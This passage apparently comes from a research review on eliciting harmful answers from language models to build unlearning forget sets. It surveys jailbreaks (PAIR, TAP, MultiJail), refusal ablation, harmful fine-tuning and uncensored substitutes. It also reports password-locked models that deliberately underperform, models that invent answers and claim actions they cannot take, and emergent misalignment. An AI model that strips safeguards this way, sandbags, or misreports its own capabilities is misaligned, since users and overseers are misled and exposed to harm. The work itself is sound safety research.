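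Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. They trained a capable model to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability by training the model without the password. They could check how much of the ability had come back by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password. A real aligned model has no password, so there is no known best performance to compare against.

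On tasks with long answers, such as programming or solving mathematics problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries so little information.

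The training also restored abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics restored the others, and training on one subject often restored subjects locked with a different password. But demonstrations from a field that the researchers had never locked had little effect. The ordinary Llama model that kept its refusals after training on 400 harmless conversations similarly shows that the training has to involve the behaviour being held back.

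When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, they outperformed Llama 7B but often did far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore make a model seem more knowledgeable than it was, by adding facts from the examples, or less knowledgeable, by pulling its answers down toward the level of a weaker model.

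Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it works well only if the locked model already gives a correct answer now and then. It recovered most of the programming ability when the model's visible behaviour was good enough for that. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that correct answers hardly ever appeared. Training made much less progress there because there were few correct answers to reward.

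All of these locks came from fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some very small models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but it still worked. Refusal training also comes late in a model's development, so it probably resembles the fine-tuned locks, which were easier to remove.

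Later work has tested whether the result generalizes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit from than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Its experiments used tasks with clear correct answers, which harmful requests often lack. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as the most widely adopted elicitation method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a method that patches activations without retraining the weights did as well as fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning probably did not have to teach the models the ability.

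For harmful fine-tuning, the amount of data is the best guide to whether a model's answers reflect what it already knew. Eighty examples are too few to teach a model a whole subject, but it can learn the answers they contain. Answers to questions close to the training examples are therefore suspect, while a detailed and correct answer on a subject the examples never touched is good evidence of earlier knowledge. To avoid collecting answers the model has just learned, a developer can fine-tune on one group of questions and collect answers to another. Comparing the answers with those of an ablated copy would give a second check, because ablation doesn't train the model on any answers. Relearning tests have the same problem, since a lost capability may return because the training data contained it.

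### Borrowing an uncensored model

Borrowing a model that someone else has changed takes the least work. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and a researcher can download one and ask it for harmful answers. Borrowing is also the only one of the four routes available to someone who can neither train nor edit the model that will undergo unlearning.

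However, the answers reflect what another model learned. In the tart example, the developer may borrow a model trained on different cookbooks. Its recipes could include an almond cream that the town's model never learned, and leave out a shortcrust method that the town's model has memorized. Unlearning would then target the almond cream and leave the shortcrust in place. Removing refusals doesn't help, because the two models were trained on different books.

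The severity of the mismatch depends on how closely the models are related. An ablated copy of the target model, published by someone else, is close to what the developer could have made. A fine-tuned relative shares most of the target's original training, but it may also have learned from the harmful answers its makers used, which are often undocumented. There is no particular reason to expect a model from an unrelated family to have the same knowledge as the target. Zhang and colleagues took their answers from an uncensored relative of Llama 3, whose name doesn't show whether it was ablated or fine-tuned. They checked the answers by hand, which catches bad answers but doesn't show whether a correct answer draws on knowledge the target lacks.

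### Fine-tuning to find the worst case

Developers also use these methods to judge how dangerous an open-weight model could become after release. Testing only the released version can understate the danger. On one set of long biology questions, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 because it refused to answer.

Before the release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used two separate steps. The first was the compliance training already described, and the second trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser. Only answers from the first step would suit a forget set, because that step elicits capabilities the model already has, while the second is meant to add new ones.

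After both steps, the model scored above human experts on the long biology questions but still below them on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to its greater ability. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others, and it was weaker in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached the "High" level of risk in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

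The study tested the developer's own product and did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so it understates what those rivals could do at their worst. But it used the company's strongest training methods, which few attackers could match.

Removing refusals also matters for measuring knowledge. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training by about half. To test whether this had reduced the model's knowledge, Wallace and colleagues gave the same compliance training to o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount, and compared the two. Both models' biology scores were about what their general ability would predict, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

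By 2026 such tests had become part of general guidance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before releasing weights, and adds editing, merging and compressing the model to the changes to consider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but says it remains unclear how to estimate it rigorously. The password-locked mathematics models show one difficulty. Reinforcement learning elicited little of their hidden ability, so a tester without the password could have concluded that there was little to find.

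## How the answers differ with the method used

A model that has stopped refusing may still answer badly. The tart town's developer could get one recipe with a jailbreak prompt, another from an ablated copy of the model and a third from a fine-tuned copy, and each might give a different oven temperature. Anyone who puts such answers in a forget set needs to know how much each method distorts them.

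### The jailbreak tax

Only an expert can tell whether harmful instructions would work, and even an expert can't tell how much a jailbreak has degraded them without comparing them to what the same model writes when it answers freely. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

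The experiments used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH, which are graded from level 1 to level 5. The Llama models were made to refuse either by an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, or by fine-tuning on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experiments relied on its existing safety training and used GSM8K problems reworded to trigger it, for example by changing apples to bombs. Another version, about unicorns and potions, showed whether odd wording alone made the problems harder. Before any attack, Llama-3.1-70B refused 99.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems under the system prompt and 95.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of the reworded problems.

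The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak. Original accuracy is measured before anyone makes the model refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers, so refusals do not raise the tax. Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems. If it solves 8.5 per cent of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is (93.9 − 8.5) ÷ 93.9, or 91 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues measured a tax of that size for the PAIR attack on this model, and their highest figure on any mathematics test was 92 per cent.

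The eight attacks differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. The simplest, an added instruction in the system prompt telling the model to answer after all, did not reduce accuracy on WMDP or GSM8K. Many-shot prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers also left accuracy largely intact. The attacks that rewrite the request reduced it much more. On the hardest MATH problems, PAIR removed more than 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting, removed more than 40 per cent, and so did MultiJail, which translates the request into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. GCG and AutoDAN, the other two attacks, need so much computing that Nikolić and colleagues ran them only on the two smaller Llama models.

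The attacks caused the losses, not the refusal training. If learning to refuse had damaged a model, the system-prompt attack could not have restored its full accuracy. Models trained to refuse one subject also did about as well as before on others. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 83.6 per cent on social science and humanities questions before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics and 84.6 per cent afterwards.

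Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on GSM8K but reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and the same was true of fine-tuning and PAIR on WMDP. The difficulty of the problems did not predict the reduction either, since PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy the most on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics set.

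A wrong answer under a jailbreak can look correct. In one case, the model showed all its working but misapplied a worker's pay rises and answered 7 instead of 20. It had solved the same problem correctly when the wording was harmless.

On WMDP, many-shot prompting got answers to fewer than 20 per cent of the questions. If those questions were easier than average, the measured tax would be too low, because the baseline covers all the questions. Taxes on WMDP and GSM8K are also not on the same scale, because guessing alone scores 25 per cent on WMDP. Llama-3.1-70B, with a WMDP baseline of 79.2 per cent, could lose all its knowledge and still show a tax of only 68 per cent.

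### From mathematics to hazardous topics

One wrong number makes the answer to a mathematics problem wrong, but a tart recipe can still work despite a mistake about the sugar. The accuracy losses on GSM8K may therefore overstate how much the attacks degrade written instructions. The WMDP questions are closer to the subjects that safety unlearning targets, and some attacks lowered accuracy there too, but choosing among four options is very different from writing out a procedure.

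The refusals were also artificial in most of the tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model tested with its own safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers from it more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent, much less than the 91 per cent loss with artificial refusals. Because both the model and the kind of refusal differed, the comparison can't show which caused the smaller loss.

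Souly and colleagues used jailbreaks to put forbidden questions to a model without safety training. Such a model answers with or without a jailbreak, so if a jailbreak lowers the quality of its answers, the cause must be lost capability rather than unwillingness. They also used the same jailbreaks to put harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that made aligned models more willing to answer tended to lower both the quality of the unaligned model's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores. Attacks that disguise a request in an unusual encoding often seemed especially damaging.

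This seems to conflict with Nikolić and colleagues' results, which showed no correlation, but eight attacks are too few to settle the matter. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The two studies also measure quality differently. A wrong answer can still get a high StrongREJECT score if it is specific and convincing enough. The most effective jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' tests used one language model to attack another, as PAIR does, and PAIR reduced accuracy in mathematics the most.

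Studies disagree on whether the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, is smaller in better models. Nikolić and colleagues found it about as high in Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as in the versions with 8 and 70 billion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and found that more capable models lost less. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all of the attacks. Models that reason at length before answering may have time that the Llama models lacked to work out what a disguised request means. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies also differ in model family, attacks and subject matter. The newer study used a single model family, simple jailbreaks and harmless biology questions.

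It concludes that developers assessing risk should not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model's answers worse. The older results may still be the better guide for safety unlearning, because most unlearning experiments use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Scoring answers for validity

Souly and colleagues suspect that jailbreak developers usually exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work. Two evaluations from 2026 measured this exaggeration by checking whether the answers would be of any use.

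Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers into five categories. If the request is for a plum tart recipe, an apology is "rejective" and an essay on orchards is "irrelevant". "Make the pastry, add the fruit and bake" is "unhelpful" because it is too vague to follow, and a recipe that says to bake the tart at room temperature is "incorrect". Only an accurate and detailed recipe is "successful". The researchers ran five jailbreaks on four older models with 200 AdvBench requests, had five graduate students judge the answers by majority vote, and compared these judgments with those of automatic judges. The table gives success rates averaged over the twenty combinations of jailbreak and model.

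| Judge | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, rating harmfulness | 38.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1 |
| Five graduate students | 11.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' program | 9.7 |

GPT-4 overstated success by 27 points on average. The HarmBench classifier, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare prompting methods, passed about three times as many answers as the students did. That ratio may not hold for prefilling or newer models, but it indicates how many candidate answers for a forget set might be unusable. For each of six automatic judges, the data list exactly the same success rate for PAIR on Vicuna-7B as on GPT-4o-mini. This looks like a copying error, but leaving out either column would barely change the averages.

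The attacks failed in different ways. Most of PAIR's failures were refusals, except on Vicuna, the least guarded of the models. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and nests it inside another task, drew few refusals but many vague answers. Its rewording sometimes changed the request, for instance from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. CodeChameleon, which wraps requests in code and encryption, confused the weaker models. The disguises also left code and role-play text in the answers, which Liu and colleagues blame for the poor performance of OpenAI's moderation tool. It flagged only about 2 per cent of the answers on average.

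*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that an answer's steps work in the order given. The answer must also be relevant, correct and complete enough to act on. The paper's program, SEAV, splits the answer into steps and checks each one against web sources. It then shuffles the steps, has a language model work out which must come before which, and compares the result with the original order. A tart recipe with correct quantities fails this check if it says to fill the pastry case before making it. A model then rates the whole answer's usability from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a success.

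Wu and colleagues sampled 807 answers from five collections, and about 40 per cent of them consisted of ordered steps. They ran SEAV on answers of this kind from four of the collections, using only those already labelled in the collections as successful jailbreaks.

| Collection | Labelled successful | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
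| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 (0.0%) |

Overall, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 answers, or 24 per cent. These rejections contradict the older labels, and nobody has independently checked whether SEAV or the labels were right. On another 262 answers that people had labelled, SEAV agreed with the labels 91.6 per cent of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0 per cent, so SEAV's elaborate checking did not improve accuracy in general.

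SEAV did better on answers that look right but aren't. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from models that, given the choice, had written something harmful-looking with deliberate errors instead of refusing. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5 per cent of these. SEAV accepted far fewer, but still 42.2 per cent. The researchers also reordered harmless how-to guides so that some step came before one it depended on. Of the guides each method had accepted in the original order, StrongREJECT rejected 1.5 per cent after the change and SEAV rejected 61.0 per cent. When the new order still worked, SEAV rejected only 9.6 per cent.

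Completeness remains the hardest of the four requirements to check. SEAV mainly verifies the steps an answer includes and can overlook missing steps. In a follow-up check across three test sets, only 60.3 per cent of the relevant answers had enough specific detail, and instructions as vague as "drill a hole" could pass.

The two studies disagree about how often answers fail because of errors. Liu and colleagues found that few failures were "incorrect", and they attribute those few to the models' own limits. Wu and colleagues traced most of SEAV's rejections to false claims or faulty procedure. The difference may come from how the answers were selected. Liu and colleagues' program discards vague answers before it checks any facts, while Wu and colleagues began with answers that other judges had already passed. Liu and colleagues also checked correctness against reference answers from GPT-3.5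 Turbo, an old model, so their check probably missed some mistakes.

### Altered models that comply about equally

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared harmful fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and refusal ablation on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of training used 64 harmful requests. All six altered models scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, but their abilities, measured by percentage scores on four standard tests, were very different.

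| Model | Version | ARC-Challenge (science) | IFEval (following instructions) | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 45.5 | 68.9 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned | 37.6 | 24.9 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 66.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen | Ablated | 45.2 | 69.5 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Llama | Original | 51.8 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 76.9 |
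| Llama | Fine-tuned | 32.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama | Ablated | 52.2 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 77.0 |

Fine-tuning nearly destroyed Llama's ability to do mathematics and programming, while reinforcement learning and ablation changed its scores in these areas by about three points at most. But both lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score fell from 55.0 to 45.0 with reinforcement learning and to 50.8 with ablation.

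This is almost the opposite of Nikolić and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning preserves accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues trained on correct answers to the same kind of question they tested, while Kabir and Tiganj trained on harmful answers and tested unrelated skills. Kabir and Tiganj also acknowledge that they did not match the settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they stopped fine-tuning early, the models complied noticeably less, and when they continued, the models deteriorated. They ran each method once per model, so the amount of damage may be partly due to their settings or to chance. These results don't show that fine-tuning always ruins a model, but developers should test a fine-tuned copy's general abilities before collecting answers from it.

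### Valid answers and invented ones

Kabir and Tiganj then checked the quality of the harmful answers, using requests from HarmBench and from BabyBLUE, a benchmark that separates real harmful content from invented content. In another test, they asked about things that do not exist and counted how often the models described them anyway.

| Model | Version | Complied (%) | Valid share of compliant answers (%) | Described nonexistent things (%) |
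|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 23.6 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned | 67.3 | 80.2 | 96.8 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 75.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen | Ablated | 68.7 | 78.3 | 75.5 |
| Llama | Original | 23.3 | 93.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama | Fine-tuned | 46.0 | 67.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 80.7 | 82.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama | Ablated | 77.6 | 77.4 | 12.5 |

The fine-tuned Llama complied with fewer than half of these requests, although it had scored 4.9 out of 5 on AdvBench. The three methods therefore produced equally harmful answers on AdvBench but not on these requests.

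Usually, between a fifth and a third of the altered models' compliant answers were invalid. Reinforcement learning gave the highest valid share among the altered Llamas but the lowest among the altered Qwens. The original models had higher valid shares than the altered ones, but they answered far fewer requests, and those may have been easier.

Reinforcement learning made both models describe nonexistent things almost every time. If a user asked such a model for the recipe of a tart that no baker has ever made, it would probably supply one. Kabir and Tiganj call this capability-blind compliance. It also affected what the models said about their own actions, and one claimed to have done something outside the conversation that it had no means of doing. The reward may explain this, since it favoured going along with requests and never rewarded admitting a limit. Kabir and Tiganj then trained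 the models a little further on 16 requests, rewarding them for acknowledging what they could not do. The rate at which the models made things up fell to 78.8 per cent in Qwen and 2.0 per cent in Llama, while harmful compliance fell by only one to five points.

The Llama trained by reinforcement learning described nonexistent things 97.0 per cent of the time, yet 82.4 per cent of its compliant answers to harmful requests were valid. Most harmful requests concern real things that the model has information about. The risk for a forget set comes from questions that go beyond the model's information, because the model will invent answers to them.

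Kabir and Tiganj also used reinforcement learning with only eight requests, all from one category of harm, such as deception. The resulting models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories; the main exception was the model trained on privacy requests. This fits Huang and colleagues' evidence that such training teaches a general tendency to answer.

### Judgement and internal change

The altered models differed in how well they could still recognise harm. Kabir and Tiganj asked each one to rate whether harmful requests broke safety policy, how firmly an assistant should refuse them, and how much practical help they asked for. After reinforcement learning, Qwen and Llama both rated the requests much as the original models did, but carried them out when asked. After fine-tuning, this judgement collapsed in both models. Ablation weakened it in Qwen and barely affected it in Llama.

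The models' descriptions of their own behaviour were of little use. Most of the altered Qwen models wrongly rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests.

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the surviving judgement had any effect by adding an instruction to consider safety before answering. The harmfulness scores of the models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. Those of the fine-tuned models fell from 4.8 to 4.1 for Qwen and from 4.9 to 2.5 for Llama. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell slightly further than that of the Llama trained by reinforcement learning, so Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that fine-tuned models hardly respond to the instruction is true only of Qwen. However, fine-tuning had badly damaged Llama, and its lower score may reflect poor answers as much as caution.

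The models' activations show a similar pattern. Kabir and Tiganj gave the original and altered models the same harmful requests and compared, layer by layer, which requests each model represented as similar to one another. The models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals, differing mainly in the later layers, and the fine-tuned models differed most. Kabir and Tiganj then put the original refusal signal back into the activations. This restored much of the refusal lost to ablation, some of that lost to reinforcement learning, and none of that lost to fine-tuning. Ablation had evidently removed something specific, while fine-tuning had changed the model too widely for one correction to repair. They warn that these comparisons are descriptive and do not prove whether safety knowledge has survived or disappeared.

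A model fine-tuned on harmful data can still refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. When asked a selection of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, the model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should rule over people. It still refused most openly harmful requests. A version trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them but rarely gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. The difference matters for collecting harmful answers because a model that has learned to hide flaws in its work may also sabotage its answers to harmless requests, such as one for a recipe.

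### The methods side by side

The table combines these findings with those on prefilling, disclaimers and ablation from earlier sections. "Valid" is the share of compliant answers that passed Kabir and Tiganj's check, shown as the lower and higher figures from their two models. "Not measured" means none of these studies measured the property separately for that method.

| Method | Accuracy | Completeness | Style traces | Source of knowledge | Side effects |
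|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompts | Little loss | Not measured | Not measured | Target model, perhaps also the sample dialogues | None on the weights |
| Translated prompts (MultiJail) | Over 40% lost on the hardest mathematics | Not measured | Not measured | Target model | None on the weights |
| Rewritten prompts (PAIR, TAP) | PAIR lost 91% on school mathematics | Failures mostly refusals | Not measured | Target model | None on the weights |
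| Optimised prompts (GCG, AutoDAN) | No clear link between loss and success | Not measured | Not measured | Target model | None on the weights |
| Nested or coded prompts (ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon) | Few failures due to factual errors | Many answers vague or off the request | Leftover code and role-play text | Target model | None on the weights |
| Prefilling | Not measured | Not measured | The researcher's opening words | Target model | None on the weights |
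| Harmful fine-tuning | 67–80% valid | Not measured | Not measured | Target model and the training answers | Mathematics down 9 to 75 points; frequent invention |
| Reinforcement learning | 76–82% valid | Not measured | Not measured | Target model | Near-constant invention about nonexistent things |
| Refusal ablation | 77–78% valid | Not measured | Disclaimers often remain | Target model | Usually small, but 19 points of mathematics lost in one model |
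| Uncensored substitute | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Another model | None on the target model |

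## Building a forget set from harmful questions and answers

To build a usable forget set from elicited answers, a researcher has to choose the questions, obtain and check the answers, deal with any jailbreak wording, write refusals, add a retain set and hold back some questions for testing. Some researchers have tested these choices, but many have only assumed they were right.

### One forget set from start to finish

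In a fairly simple example, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 training questions at random from HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and kept the other 100 for testing. They put each training question plainly to an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B, so the answers contained no jailbreak wording. They read every answer and replaced the unsatisfactory ones with newly generated answers. To produce the refusals, they told GPT-4o to refuse each question and explain why. For the retain set, they took 1,000 ordinary dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection.

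They used this one set for all the training methods they compared, so the methods are comparable, but we learn little about the data. The only parts they tried leaving out were the refusals and the retain set.

### Other sources of harmful answers

Some researchers use existing question-and-answer pairs instead of eliciting new answers. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection with human safety labels. They argue that bad examples are cheaper to collect than good ones, because users and testers report them, whereas good answers often need paid writers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, compared seven unlearning methods using 1,400 items from BeaverTails, a similar collection.

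Other papers get the harmful answers from an uncensored model. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2024) put all 520 AdvBench requests to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, and *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) did the same. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) used an uncensored model to write both the questions and the answers. Its method trains a model until the model's activations on harmful answers no longer resemble the original ones.

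Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) also started from PKU-SafeRLHF in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, but they used the pairs to train a deliberately harmful model and then subtracted what that model had learned.

| Paper | Harmful questions | Harmful answers | Refusals | Material protecting other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 from HarmBench | Uncensored Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 1,000 UltraChat dialogues |
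| Lu and colleagues (Eraser) | 520 from AdvBench | Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored | Target model | Target model's answers about things named in the harmful answers |
| Li and colleagues (Constrained Knowledge Unlearning) | 520 from AdvBench | Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored | None | Alpaca, used only to choose which weights to freeze |
| Zou and colleagues (circuit breakers) | Written by an uncensored model | Uncensored model | In the retain set, for Llama 3 only | UltraChat and XSTest |
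| Yao and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | None | TruthfulQA |
| Liu and colleagues (subtraction) | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | None | TruthfulQA |
| Zhao and colleagues (comparison of methods) | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | None | TruthfulQA |

An aligned model can sometimes supply harmful material without a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues needed examples of harmful actions, such as calls to a program that sends messages, for a version of their method aimed at AI agents. One language model wrote the requests, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an aligned model, carried them out.

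### Choosing the questions

A long list of questions can cover few topics. Lu and colleagues found 139 distinct topics among AdvBench's 520 requests, an average of nearly four requests per topic. Training on the whole set unintentionally gives the repeated topics extra weight.

To test how much the choice of topic matters, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each, and attacked every copy with questions from all six. Each copy resisted attacks well in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, also gave better protection in the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral-7B's resistance depended less on whether the training and test categories matched.

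Some harms may need a different kind of question. After unlearning with the HarmBench set, Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 with 240 questions from AIR-Bench, which covers 16 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies. Many of the remaining failures involved requests that didn't rely on any particular harmful fact, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. In others, the same instructions could serve a lawful purpose, so the harm depended on context. In the tart town, a request to rank job applicants by how likely they are to bake would be of the first kind. The model needs no recipe to answer it, so a forget set of recipes would probably not help.

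### Checking the answers

Zhang and colleagues don't define what made an answer unsatisfactory. A reader can easily spot a refusal or a change of subject, but recognising a wrong step takes knowledge of the topic. Safety labels don't solve this, because they record whether people judged an answer harmful, not whether it would work. Lu and colleagues don't describe checking their answers.

If the uncensored model generates an instruction for the tart developer to bake at room temperature, unlearning would make that sentence improbable but might not make the correct temperature any less likely. None of these papers compared accurate answers with inaccurate ones, but Lu and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing every harmful answer with random tokens. They then attacked the resulting models with AIM, a hand-written jailbreak prompt. The table shows how many of the 520 requests succeeded,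 calculated from their percentages, and the average score on seven general benchmarks.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Successful attacks | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102 | 63.6 |
| Full method, harmful answers | 3 | 63.8 |
| Full method, random answers | 99 | 63.6 |
| Unlearning only, random answers | 28 | 61.7 |

Random answers gave almost no protection when the training also preserved refusals and general knowledge. When the training did not preserve these, random answers blocked many attacks, but the model became less capable overall, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it had partly lost the ability to follow instructions of any kind. The content of the harmful answers therefore mattered. It is still unclear how accurate they need to be, since a fluent but mistaken recipe is much closer to a real one than to random tokens.

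### Jailbreak wording

The questions in a forget set are usually plainer than the attacks the model will face. Lu and colleagues put random text before and after each question during training, and changed it on every pass, so the model would learn to withhold the answer regardless of the surrounding text. Without the random text, successful AIM attacks rose from 3 to 20 out of 520.

Zou and colleagues also added harmful answers without their questions to the forget set. A harmful request moves an aligned model towards refusal, so a question followed by a harmful answer may not put the model in the same state as a successful jailbreak. A harmful answer alone comes closer. For Llama 3, adding these entries cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent, with almost no loss in conversational quality.

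Zhang and colleagues used neither technique and still got strong protection, though they ran no version with altered questions for comparison.

These experiments all concern the question, so they don't show how much difference it makes to remove jailbreak wording, such as a persona's catchphrase, from the answer. Removing it is still a sensible precaution for anyone who elicits answers with jailbreak prompts. Researchers who use an uncensored model don't face this problem.

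### Pairing each question with a refusal

Yao and colleagues deliberately trained without refusals because they assumed that a developer with little money would have no examples of good answers. They accepted blank space or nonsense as replies to harmful questions. Zhao and colleagues consider such replies irresponsible in an assistant and count only a direct refusal as a success. When Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of their training, Llama and Mistral answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition.

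The evidence on whether training on refusals makes a model harder to attack is mixed. Leaving refusals out of Eraser raised successful AIM attacks from 3 to 15 out of 520. But when Zou and colleagues left them out of their retain set, the average attack success rate fell from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at conversation. The two studies used different models, attacks and training methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether refusals help. The stronger reason to include refusals is that users get an intelligible reply.

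The refusals can come from the target model, as in Eraser, or from another model, as in Zhang and colleagues' set. The target model's own refusals keep its usual style, but this works only if it refuses reliably. Zhang and colleagues' baseline version of Mistral, fine-tuned on the ordinary dialogues alone, complied with 63 per cent of the plain training questions. A developer who used its replies as refusals without reading them would train it to comply. Using GPT-4o's refusals avoids this problem, though the target model may also pick up GPT-4o's phrasing. None of these studies compared the two sources.

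### Adding a retain set

Zhang and colleagues also tested unlearning without the retain set of ordinary dialogues. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell to 3.23, compared with 6.78 with the retain set. Mistral's fell to 4.13, compared with 5.55. Most of this damage did not show up on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where leaving out the dialogues lowered Llama's score by only 1.1 points and Mistral's by 0.5.

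A general retain set may also miss damage to knowledge closely related to the target. Lu and colleagues found that a model which had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the ordinary uses of one chemical. So they had GPT-3.5-turbo extract the things named in each harmful answer, used ten templates to turn these into harmless questions, and collected the target model's original answers. For a plum tart recipe, this would produce questions such as what an oven is for and where to find plums.

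Leaving these questions out lowered Eraser's average on the seven general benchmarks by only 0.33 points. But those benchmarks weren't designed to test knowledge of the things mentioned in the harmful answers, so this was a weak test of the idea.

There is a tradeoff in how close the retain set should be to the forget set. Questions about pastry protect the model's knowledge of pastry, but enough of them could teach it how to make the tart again. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking harmless examples from a different subject area. They used TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is a rather narrow sample of what a model should keep. Liu, Dou and colleagues also used it, as did Zhao, Hu and colleagues.

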